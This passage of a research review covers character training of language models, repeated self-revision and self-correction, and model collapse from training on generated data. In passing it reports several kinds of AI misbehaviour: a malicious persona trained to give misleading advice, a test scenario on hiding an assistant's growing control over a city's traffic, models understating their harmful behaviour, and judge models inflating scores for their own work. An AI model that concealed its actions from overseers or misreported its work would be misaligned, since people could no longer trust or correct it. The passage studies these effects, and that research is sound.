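| More coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than distillation only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The classifier results are stronger than the coherence results. The coherence judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the preferred training answers, so it may have favoured writing that resembled its own. This is less of a concern for the last row, where both models had learned from GLM. For Gemma, the advantage over prompting was about one standard error above an even split.

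GLM also judged a test of preferences. A model had to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without naming its choice, and GLM inferred the choice from the model's answer. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits for each model. The average rank correlation between the three models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

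Maiya and colleagues interpret this as different models converging on one persona. The constitution may not be the only cause, because all three students also imitated the same teacher. Part of the rise could also be statistical. The untrained models had weak preferences, and many traits scored about the same, so small errors could reorder them and lower the correlation. Training spread the scores out, which makes a ranking more reliable even if the underlying preferences haven't become more similar.

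The paper reports little or no effect on general ability except from the malicious persona, whose constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, that persona reduced Llama's score from 45.9% to 34.1% and Qwen's from 54.7% to 35.6%. But Qwen's score also fell with the benign personas, to 47.9% for flourishing and 47.4% for loving. The standard errors are about 1.2 points, so drops of about seven points are unlikely to be chance. They don't reflect a general loss of accuracy, since Qwen gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, and the other two models, Llama and Gemma, didn't show the same fall on TruthfulQA with the loving persona.

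Character training may also affect what a model represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained and prompted models to play characters such as Aristotle, who held outdated beliefs, and used probes to estimate from the models' internal activations which statements they represented as true. Prompting and plain SFT changed what the models said but barely changed these representations. Open Character Training shifted them somewhat, most clearly in a larger model. If that result holds, a model trained on a persona may represent some of the persona's false beliefs as true as well as state them.

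Maiya and colleagues trained only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They recommend using human raters and other judges, and note that their benchmarks left out programming, creative writing and longer practical tasks.

### Side effects and how they change during training

Training a model on a persona can change traits outside that persona, even if the model passes every test of the persona's own traits. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous 2026 paper then under review, examined this using Qwen 2.5 7B models trained on 11 constitutions, scoring each model against all 11. The scores came from *EigenBench* (2025), in which models judge one another's answers against a constitution, and the judges that the others trust most get more weight. The test questions were 200 moral dilemmas.

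Models scored an average of 156 points higher than the original on the trait they had trained for. The scale is logarithmic, and 400 points represent a tenfold difference in the underlying trust score, so 156 points is a factor of about 2.5. Sycophancy rose the most, by 241 points, or a factor of four. Goodness rose by only 15, probably because Qwen's makers had already trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest. Every other constitution, including the loving one, reduced the goodness score.

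Most surprisingly, the model trained to be sarcastic scored 140 points higher than the original on the malicious constitution, while the model trained to be malicious scored 115 points higher. The sarcasm constitution looks fairly harmless, so this result suggests that training the model to adopt a manner also changed its values. Prompting the original model to be sarcastic didn't have the same effect.

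This calls for caution, partly because a judge model can take sarcasm literally. In one of the published examples, the assistant must decide whether to hide its growing control over a city's traffic. It enthusiastically says yes, then mocks the idea as something a traffic dictator would do, which sounds more like an objection than consent. The researchers also acknowledge that their scoring method assumes a model that fits a constitution is a good judge of it, and that this may not hold for a malicious one.

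They also tracked the loving persona through training. Much of the gain in lovingness came early. Some checkpoints partway through DPO scored at least as high as the final DPO checkpoint, though the highest score came after introspection. The other traits kept changing throughout, and goodness fell during DPO as lovingness rose. A developer who monitors only the intended trait could therefore stop at the checkpoint that scores best on it without noticing that another trait has drifted.

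It is harder to tell which stage caused the side effects in the main comparison. According to the main text, the researchers used the adapters (small sets of added weights) released by Maiya and colleagues, which combine both stages. But according to the appendix, they used checkpoints from the end of DPO. If the appendix is right, the side effects would come from imitating the teacher, not from the model's own account of itself.

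In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave loving, sarcastic and malicious prompts to models trained on each of those characters. Training accounted for 95% of the explained variation in loving scores but only 43% of that in malicious scores, and a loving prompt removed most of the effect of malicious training. The researchers suggest that earlier training towards good behaviour makes a benign character easier for a model to maintain.

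### Detail that nobody wrote

Maiya and colleagues use the introspection stage to teach the model finer details of its character than the constitution gives, by having the model generate them. They speculate that the final model picks up quirks this way. There is a good case for this stage, because the constitution's ten statements don't settle how a nonchalant assistant should talk to someone whose father has just died. If the model doesn't work that out from the persona, it will probably fall back on its earlier habits.

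The better F1 scores show that the stage helps, but not that the added detail is the reason. Introspection supplies 12,000 more examples of the persona, and 2,000 of them are long conversations, which could help on a test that requires a second turn. The paper calls for experiments that vary the amount, diversity and source of this data.

Some of the detail is false. Asked for a biography, the nonchalant Llama said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. The principles mostly restate the persona, but the model made up the expansion of its name, and SFT raises the probability of that expansion along with the rest. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught a model the facts of its constitution better than chats did. They suggest this is because a model trained on chats may learn that the assistant makes up answers about itself.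 If they are right, a chat in which the assistant really did make something up is even worse training data.

Models' self-descriptions also tend to be generic and flattering. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared these descriptions with the models' measured behaviour. Different models described themselves similarly, and each description predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as the describer's own. Asking in the first person mostly added a favourable bias, and models understated harmful behaviour compared with their answers about a generic agent. A model that fills gaps in its character by introspection may therefore add mostly the traits of a pleasant, standard assistant rather than individual ones. In character training, an inaccurate self-description isn't quite a mistake, because it is a target that training may make true. But a flattering description leaves out the model's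 faults, so training on it gives the model no particular help in correcting them.

Repeating this training also raises what *Strangers to Themselves* calls a fixed-point problem. The researchers trained four models on records of their own measured behaviour. One round taught a model about its earlier behaviour but also changed the model. In the notation of the first section, training on an accurate description of M(0) produces M(1), which that description may not fit. A description is stable only if it still fits the model that results from training on it. Open Character Training stops after one round, so it doesn't show whether further rounds would approach a stable description or keep adding new detail.

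Anthropic openly favours some elaboration. It compares the constitution to a trellis that leaves room for growth, and invites Claude to treat the constitution's values as its own to "explore and build on". The document pipeline in *Teaching Claude Why* is stricter. Claude is expected to describe how it behaves in particular situations, and may invent these applications, but it may not invent anything about the constitution's contents. This distinction can be hard to maintain, because enough invented applications amount to a new principle.

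Unplanned detail can also be welcome. Claude 3 Opus often explained its motives, a habit some observers connect with unusually good alignment. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* argues that the habit came from character training, which was new with that generation. Others in that discussion maintain that Claude 3 Sonnet, from the same generation, was less deeply aligned. If so, character training can't be the whole explanation.

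Whether such detail counts as elaboration or as unapproved content depends largely on whether people can see and reject it. People edited the draft text that a Claude model supplied for the constitution, and Anthropic published the result. But if a model invents a principle in one of 10,000 self-reflections, that principle goes into the weights, quite possibly without anyone having read it. A developer could have a model list the traits that appear in the self-reflections but not in the constitution, ask people to approve or reject them, and then test whether the trained model shows the rejected traits.

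Approving the text might still not be enough, because a model may infer behaviour that the text doesn't mention. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tests this by training models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five ideas of what the model is. The dialogues exclude anything that states or implies a preference, intention, action or value, and a separate model checks every exchange. Since the data mention no behaviour, any change in behaviour after training must come from what the model infers from its self-image. The sarcastic Qwen may be another example, if its judges read it correctly, because its constitution describes a way of talking and yet its malice scores went up.

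## What repeated revision does to a text when the model stays fixed

A developer can run any number of revision passes before training on the result. Later passes are worth running only if they still change the text and the changes improve it.

### How quickly a text settles

In July 2026, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. In each pass, the model received the paper's title and the latest version of the abstract, but no earlier versions. Every pass used the same instructions, which were to make the writing clearer and more concise while preserving every claim and number.

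They measured the size of each edit as the edit distance between consecutive versions divided by the length of the longer one, so a value of 0.05 means about one character in twenty changed. An abstract counted as settled once two passes in a row stayed within the limits given in the first section, an edit below 2% and a change in word count below 3%. They used the model's default temperature and then temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable one.

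| Measure | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that settled | 100% | 100% |
| Average time to settle, in passes | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| Abstracts that came back unchanged at least once | 94% | 100% |
| Average time until this first happened, in passes | 4.66 | 2.60 |
| Abstracts unchanged by the tenth pass | 56% | 92% |
| Average edit in the tenth pass | 0.55% | 0.03% |

At the default temperature, the average edit closely follows this curve:

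edit(t) = 0.0585 · exp(−0.923t) + 0.0070

Here t is 0 for the first pass, so the curve gives edits of about 0.066, 0.030, 0.016 and 0.011 for the first four passes. The part above the floor of 0.0070 shrinks by 60% with each pass. The curve fits three parameters to only ten averages, so it summarises the decline well but is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. The averages also include abstracts that did not change. In the tenth pass, 56% of the abstracts came back unchanged, and the rest changed by about 1.25% on average.

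At temperature 0, every abstract came back unchanged at least once, yet four of the 50 changed in the tenth pass. If the model always gave the same output for the same input, an abstract that had come back unchanged could never change again, so some randomness must have remained.

The experiment's conditions made the abstracts more likely to settle. They were already polished, and the instructions were to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid needless synonyms. By contrast, the procedure in Constitutional AI required a revision in every pass, and the answer about stealing groceries kept changing. The 2025 abstracts might also have settled quickly because some authors had already used a language model to write them. But 15 abstracts from 2020, before such use was common, took only slightly longer to settle. At temperature 0, the first edit changed about 7.6% of their text,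 compared with 5.9% for the 2025 abstracts.

The evidence that the final versions were better is weak. One judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, the first revision and the tenth revision of ten abstracts. It rated the tenth revision highest every time and reported no loss of meaning. Its average score for conciseness rose from 3.9 to 4.2 after the first pass and to 5.0 by the tenth, so most of the gain came after the first pass, which made the largest edit. A judge model given three versions side by side may exaggerate small differences between them, and no human expert checked the result.

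### Texts that cycle or keep changing

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found less settled behaviour when models rephrased single sentences. They had four fairly small models rephrase each of the opening sentences of 450 documents (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news) 50 times. The process is "Markovian" because each version depends only on the one before it.

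When the models always chose the most probable token, most sentences reached a fixed form or a short cycle within a few passes. Qwen 2.5 7B changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue" and back indefinitely. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same sentence, alternated between a version in which a story "commences" and one in which a narrative "begins", and never returned to the original. The wording a text settles into therefore depends on the model as well as the text.

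Cycles like these occur because, when each version fully determines the next, a version that appears a second time is followed by the same sequence as before. A limit on length leaves only finitely many possible texts, so a repeat must come eventually, although this argument doesn't show that it will come soon.

A cycle can also keep a stopping rule from triggering if the rule checks only the latest edit. "Begin" and "start" differ in all five letters, which is 20% of Qwen's sentence, so the edit distance would stay at 20% on every pass. Comparing each new version with all earlier ones would reveal the cycle after two passes.

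Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced many more distinct sentences, and some chains were still producing new ones when the experiment ended. The similarity between consecutive versions went up and down instead of rising steadily. Longer sentences tended to have more versions, but the correlation between length and number of versions varied widely. For GPT-4o mini with sampling, it was 0.64 on book summaries and 0.23 on film scripts.

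Geng and colleagues also translated sentences into another language and back, and again some chains settled while others kept changing. Alternating between GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash didn't eliminate repeats. With whole paragraphs, exact repeats were uncommon within 50 passes, but individual sentences often recurred, so part of a text can settle while the rest keeps changing.

One reason to expect some convergence is that applying the same revision pass to two collections of texts can't increase their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Different starting texts can still end in different cycles, and variety can still grow, since sampling can turn one sentence into dozens of different ones.

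Wu and colleagues also used sampling, at the default temperature, but their abstracts settled. The models and texts differed, but the difference in instructions is probably an important part of the explanation. A request to rephrase calls for new wording even when the old wording is fine, whereas Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to leave good sentences alone.

### Why a settled answer can still be wrong

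Edit distance is a poor measure of whether a text is correct. Correcting the bread answer from 80 °C to 35 °C would change two characters. In a 400-character answer, that is a 0.5% edit, which would count as no real change under the settling rule. The same would be true of a revision that replaced a correct temperature with 80 °C.

To follow accuracy through repeated passes, suppose that a pass corrects a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability d. If a(t) is the share of right answers after t passes, then

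a(t+1) = (1 − d) · a(t) + c · (1 − a(t))

Accuracy stops changing when the corrections balance the spoiled answers, so that c(1 − a) = d · a. Solving for a gives a limit of c/(c + d). The gap between the current accuracy and this limit shrinks by a factor of 1 − c − d in each pass:

a(t) = c/(c + d) + (1 − c − d)^t · (a(0) − c/(c + d))

If each pass corrects 30% of the wrong answers (c = 0.3) and spoils 10% of the right ones (d = 0.1), the share of right answers approaches 75% wherever it starts. Suppose a model starts with 90 right answers out of 100. The first pass corrects three of the ten wrong answers and spoils nine of the 90 right ones, leaving 84 right. The next two passes reduce this to about 80 and then 78. A model that starts with 50 right answers rises to 60, 66 and then about 70.

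The first model gets worse even though a pass is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. It has nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so c would have to be more than nine times d for accuracy to improve. In general, a pass improves accuracy only if c/d is greater than a/(1 − a). Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, recommend continuing to revise only while this condition holds.

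The condition becomes much stricter as models improve. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that c must be more than three times d at 75% accuracy and more than 19 times d at 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time can't benefit from a pass that spoils more than one right answer in 19, even if the pass corrects every wrong answer.

Reitich uses an older result to show how little a total score can reveal. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school maths problems correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its own answers. It changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones, and as many as 17 if it also corrected all nine of its original mistakes. The totals don't show how many it corrected.

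Accuracy can also settle while the answers keep changing. At the 75% limit in the example, each pass corrects 7.5 answers in every 100 and spoils another 7.5. The texts can also stop changing before accuracy reaches its limit. If every text does so, both c and d fall to zero and accuracy stays where it is. If the example's texts stopped changing after two passes, the model that started at 90% would finish at about 80%, not 75%. The formula therefore applies only while c and d stay constant, which they do not once texts stop changing.

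### Testing the assumption of constant rates

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it over five passes. In each pass, they gave the model only the question and its latest answer. They estimated both rates from a single pass, and the resulting curve matched later accuracies well across a range of models and tasks. When they set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to different values between 0% and 100%, the model ended at the same accuracy each time.

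The prompt can change the limit that accuracy approaches. On school maths problems, asking Llama 3 8B "Are you sure?" made its accuracy fall towards a limit below its starting point. Yang and colleagues suggest trying several prompts and choosing the one with the highest limit.

Even so, there is good reason to expect c to fall. Suppose half of the wrong answers are correctable, and a pass has a 60% chance of correcting each of those. Out of 100 wrong answers, the first pass corrects 30. Only 20 of the remaining 70 are correctable, so the next pass corrects 12, and the overall rate drops from 30% to 17%. The rate drops even though the model is unchanged, because the first pass has already corrected many of the easier mistakes.

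Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found this pattern in one model but not in others. DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors in the first pass and hardly any afterwards. If it had kept up that rate and lost no corrections, it would have corrected 49% by the third pass. GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving and reached 68% and 61%. Li attributes the difference to the kinds of errors the models made. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and a slip is easier to correct than a mistaken approach to the problem.

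A study from November 2025 provides a harder test, because its models could see all their earlier answers. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, had six models, from the small SmolLM2 1.7B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, answer two sets of questions and revise each answer five times. One set involves common misconceptions, and the other asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The models answered both sets in their own words and as multiple-choice questions. Averaging the published results for the plain prompt over the six models gives these accuracies:

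| Questions and format | First answer | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, open-ended | 73.3% | 71.6% | 72.5% | 72.3% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| Misconceptions, multiple choice | 57.5% | 59.5% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 61.9% |
| Pronouns, open-ended | 21.3% | 22.2% | 23.3% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 21.7% |
| Pronouns, multiple choice | 36.5% | 35.3% | 38.2% | 37.4% | 37.5% | 38.2% |

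Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. On open-ended questions about misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 81% to 68%, while that of a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 73% to 79%. The formula can explain this if Qwen started above its limit and the Llama model started below its own. But the formula could explain almost any pair of starting and final accuracies this way, so these results are weak support for it.

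A stronger test is whether accuracy rises and then falls. If the rates are constant and c + d is below 1, accuracy moves towards its limit without reversing. Rahmani and colleagues report that corrections were common in the early passes of open-ended answering, but in later passes the models spoiled more answers than they corrected. That would require the rates to change. On the pronoun questions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 12.5% to 17.5% after two passes and was back at 12.5% after five. There seem to be only 120 questions in that set, so the rise is just six answers.

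Rahmani and colleagues attribute the late losses to semantic drift, in which revisions gradually move an answer away from the question or add inaccuracies. In one of their examples, an engineer meets a client "to discuss his payment policy" and tells him that "he" must pay on time. Llama 3.1 8B has to identify whose policy it is and who must pay. Over five passes, it reassigns the pronouns several times and rewrites the sentence to make it clearer. In its last answer, it attributes the policy to the client but no longer identifies who has to pay.

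The study infers drift mainly from the number of spoiled answers, which could have other causes. Each pass gave the model a longer history to read, so the fifth pass was a different task from the first. Yang and colleagues showed the model only the latest answer, which may be one reason their rates stayed closer to constant.

With multiple choice, the models rarely changed their answers in either direction. A fixed list of options leaves no room for drift, but it didn't help the models abandon a wrong first choice. Both c and d in the formula are therefore small, and accuracy that looks stable may be slowly approaching a poor limit. For example, rates of 0.03 and 0.01 have the same 75% limit as 0.3 and 0.1, but a model that starts at 90% would still be at 87% after five passes, compared with 76% at the higher rates.

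### When the writer is also the judge

In many revision loops, the model also decides whether a new version is better than the old one. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examined how this affects the ratings. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, translated sentences into English, wrote text that had to include given concepts, and solved maths problems. Each model criticised and revised its own output for up to ten passes, and kept a new version only if it scored that version higher than the old one.

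The translation scale ran from −25 to 0, where 0 meant no errors. The researchers measured self-preference as the model's score for its own translation minus an independent score, usually from an automatic metric that compares the translation with a reference. This gap grew over the ten passes for every model. GPT-4 and Gemini gave their translations from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo steadily higher scores, while the independent scores hardly improved.

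One Yoruba sentence means that some four-month-old mice used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4 translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and a human rater scored this at −11. GPT-4 then revised the translation twice, changing "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated". The score GPT-4 gave its own translation rose from −11 to −10 and then to 0. The human score was −12 after the first revision and −11 after the second, because neither revision corrected the mistake about diabetes.

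A graduate student also scored a sample of the Yoruba translations from before revision and after the tenth pass. By these scores, GPT-4's average overrating grew from 8.1 points to 14.6, and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations, although they became more fluent and easier to understand by an automatic measure. Greater fluency is useful for some purposes, but here it made wrong translations more convincing.

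In 2024, Pan and colleagues reported that the ratings a model gave could rise during repeated revision without a matching rise in human approval. The scores in Constitutional AI, which came from separate reward models, showed a similar pattern.

Ratings can rise like this even without self-preference. Suppose the quality of a text never changes and each rating equals that quality plus a random error. A loop that accepts a revision only when its rating goes up will finish with the highest-rated of 11 versions. Because this selects for errors that raise the rating, the final rating will tend to overstate the text's quality. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, it will be too high by about 1.6 standard deviations on average.

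Selection of this kind probably explains part of the growth in Xu and colleagues' results. In another experiment, they had models choose the translation they rated highest from several candidates. LLaMA 2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points on average and its choice from 32 candidates by 20.9.

Selection can't explain why GPT-4 overrated its translations before the first revision. To test whether models prefer their own style, Xu and colleagues had them score another system's translations, rewrite them, and score the rewrites. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the originals but overrated their own rewrites, even though rewriting had lowered the quality. This fits self-preference, but a model that can't judge Yoruba translations well might also give almost all of them middling scores. It would then underrate good translations and overrate poor ones, whoever wrote them.

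A judge model's bias toward the first option can also look like a preference for a particular answer. Reitich had a judge model choose between an original answer and three alternatives. With the original listed first, the judge kept it 79% of the time. With the order shuffled, it kept the original only 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. It still chose the first answer listed 67.5% of the time.

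Recent work suggests that labels matter as well. Chen, Su and Chiang (2026) report that the rate at which models explicitly corrected an error differed by 23 to 93 percentage points, apparently depending on the role the prompt assigned to the text. Labelling the text as memory worked best for maths, and presenting it as an ordinary user message worked best for logic problems. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to self-correct to the format of the conversation rather than a lack of ability. But some of their tests used only wrong answers, such as a set of 30 failed maths problems. These tests measure how often the model fixes wrong answers (c) but not how often it spoils right ones (d), so a label that made the model more willing to change any answer would also do well.

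These newer experiments don't measure how ratings inflate over many passes. Xu and colleagues' figures come from models of GPT-4's generation, so the effect could be considerably smaller in current models. In their tests, self-preference stopped growing after about five passes in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 but kept growing in the two smaller versions.

### What a different judge or an external check changes

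Xu and colleagues also replaced the model's feedback on its translations with feedback from a separate evaluator that could see the correct translation. The evaluator gave the location, type and severity of each error but not the correction. The model overrated its translations less, and the translations improved. In the sentence about the mice, GPT-4 got the animals, their age and their medical history right within two revisions, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. GPT-4 evidently knew enough to correct the translation but hadn't recognised the errors. In ordinary use, however, there is no correct translation for an evaluator to consult.

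A perfect check would prevent the model from revising any right answer, which makes d zero. Accuracy then follows

a(t) = 1 − (1 − c)^t · (1 − a(0))

and approaches 100% for any c above zero. With c = 0.3, a model that starts at 90% reaches 93%, 95% and 97% in three passes instead of falling to 78%. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by stopping the revision of each question as soon as the model got it right. GPT-4 showed the same contrast on the 200 maths problems. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide which of its answers it should revise, its score rose from 191 to 195 instead of falling to 183.

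Most real checks make mistakes. Suppose a check flags wrong answers with probability s and right ones with probability f, and the model revises only what the check flags. The chance of correcting a wrong answer becomes s · c, the chance of spoiling a right one becomes f · d, and the limit becomes

s · c / (s · c + f · d)

With the earlier rates, a check that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones raises the limit from 75% to 96%. If it flags both kinds equally often, s and f cancel out and the limit stays at 75%, so the check only slows the process. The same is true whether the check is a program or a second model. A second model helps to the extent that it recognises errors the first model misses. The calculation assumes that a flag doesn't affect how the model revises, but telling a model that a right answer is wrong could make it more likely to replace that answer with a wrong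 one.

A poor check can do harm in programming, where developers often have a model write both the program and its tests. *ExeCRE* (2026) found that two existing methods flagged many correct programs as faulty. In one case, a solution passed a problem's public and hidden tests but failed a test generated from unreliable reference code. With one of the two methods, ConTested, accuracy stayed below its starting level through every pass. *ExeCRE* estimates how reliable the generated tests are before acting on them, which greatly reduced false alarms and avoided the early loss of accuracy.

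Accurate information about an error doesn't always help either. Li found that all the models became worse at correcting a mistake when they were told where it was, whereas the evaluator's feedback in Xu and colleagues' experiment included locations and clearly helped. That feedback also gave each error's type and severity, and a mistranslated phrase may be easier to correct in isolation than a step in a calculation. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction worked well where reliable external feedback was available. It found no convincing success with feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

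Seeing a second model's work can make a model's answers less accurate. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions by Mistral to 500 arithmetic problems, and Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. When Mistral received Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The results differed because Llama was much better at arithmetic than Mistral. In a programming test, revision broke 28 of 357 correct programs, and adding material written by Mistral to the prompt raised that number to 100.

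A developer who can check a sample of answers before and after one revision pass can measure both rates directly. Reitich recommends counting corrected and spoiled answers separately and repeating the count whenever the task, the prompt or the information given to the model changes, because any of these changes can affect the rates.

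## Errors and lost variety when each model copies the last

When a language model is trained on a batch of an earlier model's answers, anything the batch happens to leave out can be lost permanently, and the new model can learn the mistakes in the batch along with everything else.

### What chance alone removes

The simplest case is a successor that copies its data exactly. One model writes n answers, and the next model only repeats answers picked at random from those n, so a phrase missing from all of them is permanently lost. If each of the first model's answers has a 2% chance of containing a particular phrase, the chance that none of the n answers contains it is (1 − 0.02)^n. This is about 0.55 for 30 answers and about two in a billion for 1,000.

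The phrase's expected frequency nevertheless stays at 2%. In samples of 30 that contain the phrase, its frequency is at least 3.3% (one in 30) and averages 4.4%. These make up 45% of all samples, and 45% of 4.4% is 2%. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the general result for models that copy word frequencies. The expected frequency p of a rare form doesn't change, but each round of copying adds random variation with variance p(1 − p)/n. Population geneticists call the same process Wright–Fisher drift, in which gene variants in a finite population become more or less common by chance and the rare ones tend to die out.

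Variety does shrink on average. One way to measure it is the chance D that two answers from the same model differ. When the new model answers twice, there is a 1/n chance that it repeats the same sampled answer both times, so the two can't differ. Otherwise it repeats two separately sampled answers, which differ with probability D. The expected diversity of the new model is therefore

E[D_new] = (1 − 1/n) · D

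and after t rounds the factor is (1 − 1/n)^t. With 30 answers per round, half the diversity is gone after about 20 rounds. With 1,000 answers, this takes nearly 700.

Pure copying favours no particular answer. If it goes on long enough, only one answer remains, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that each answer's chance of surviving equals its original frequency. A phrase that starts in 2% of answers therefore has a 2% chance of ending up in all of them and a 98% chance of vanishing. Drift can in principle produce a model that uses one phrase constantly, but the phrase would usually differ between independent runs, and the process would be slow. By a standard approximation from genetics, a rare phrase that takes over needs about 2n rounds on average for samples of size n, which is 60 rounds for samples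 of 30 and 2,000 for samples of 1,000. If the same phrase spreads in several separate runs, or within a few rounds of large samples, something is probably favouring it, such as a judge's taste.

The same goes for mistakes. If one answer in fifty recommends water at 80 °C, exact copying will probably eliminate the mistake but will occasionally spread it to every answer. Errors build up from round to round only if something adds new ones or makes the old ones more likely to be copied.

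Developers usually train on thousands of answers, but a dataset of 10,000 may contain only 30 about bread. For advice that only comes up in those answers, n is 30, so rare advice on a rare subject is more at risk than the size of the dataset suggests. The calculation does exaggerate the loss, because a real model also learns from its other data and doesn't forget everything its latest examples omit.

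### Errors from fitting and decoding

Real models don't copy exactly. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish sampling error from two other kinds of error. In the first, the model can't represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks gives high probability to the gap between them. In the second, the model could represent the data, but training doesn't find the right weights. Both kinds can make a model produce things that were never in its data, which sampling error alone can't do.

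These errors matter more if they go in the same direction each time, because they add up instead of partly cancelling out. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the weights of successive models as a random walk and finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

Decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, often has such a bias. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures shift probability from unlikely options to likely ones. If a model made a single choice about whether to use the phrase, with a 2% probability of using it, a temperature of 0.8 would reduce that probability to 0.77%. If each later model exactly copied the frequency in the previous model's output and was sampled in the same way, the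 phrase would fall to 0.23% and then to 0.05%. A larger sample wouldn't prevent this loss, because it doesn't come from chance.

Other common decoding methods also reduce variety. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, for instance those that together make up 95% of the probability, so it can remove a rare option in one step. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) therefore advises developers not to cut off unlikely tokens aggressively when they generate training data.

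### Replacing the data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of model collapse in *Nature* in July 2024. They distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare parts of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original and usually has much less variety.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, and wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the real text and split it into 64-token blocks. For each block, the model wrote the next 64 tokens by beam search, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on this dataset and wrote its own, and so on for nine generations.

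They measured perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The pretrained model scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real text. When later models saw only generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every generation also received a random 10% of the original data, it rose only slightly. However, models made five passes through the data in the first experiment and ten in the second, so the real text may not account for the whole difference. Even the worst models did better than the pretrained one, so they had learned something from the generated text.

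The published samples look worse than these numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original fine-tuned model continued with muddled sentences about Revival architecture. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. To test whether repetition was causing the decline, the researchers penalised it when the models produced text, but the models got worse, with about twice the perplexity of the original experiment.

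Later models generated a larger share of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, as expected if rare content was being lost. They also generated more text that the first model would almost never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues interpret this as errors introduced by earlier models.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, had already replied to an earlier version of this work, objecting that such experiments discard the old data in every round, whereas on the internet new text is added to the old. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. The table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

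| Model and sampling temperature | First model | Fourth model, data replaced | Tenth model, data replaced | Fourth model, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9M parameters), 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 | 1.74 |
| GPT-2 (9M parameters), 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2 (126M parameters), 1.0 | 1.71 | 2.23 | – | 1.59 |

Replacing the data made the models worse, especially at the low temperature. Accumulating it improved them slightly, perhaps because the larger dataset also meant more training steps. But the amount of data doesn't explain the whole difference. When the researchers replaced the data but made each synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one, the fourth small GPT-2 model still had a loss of 2.18. Access to the original "real" stories protected the later models, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories.

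Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the contrast with linear regression. There are T examples with d input features each. The true output is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from real outputs. It then generates new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model fits those. Earlier work had shown that if each round replaces the data, the expected error of the nth model is

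E_replace(n) = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

so it grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the error is

E_accumulate(n) = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

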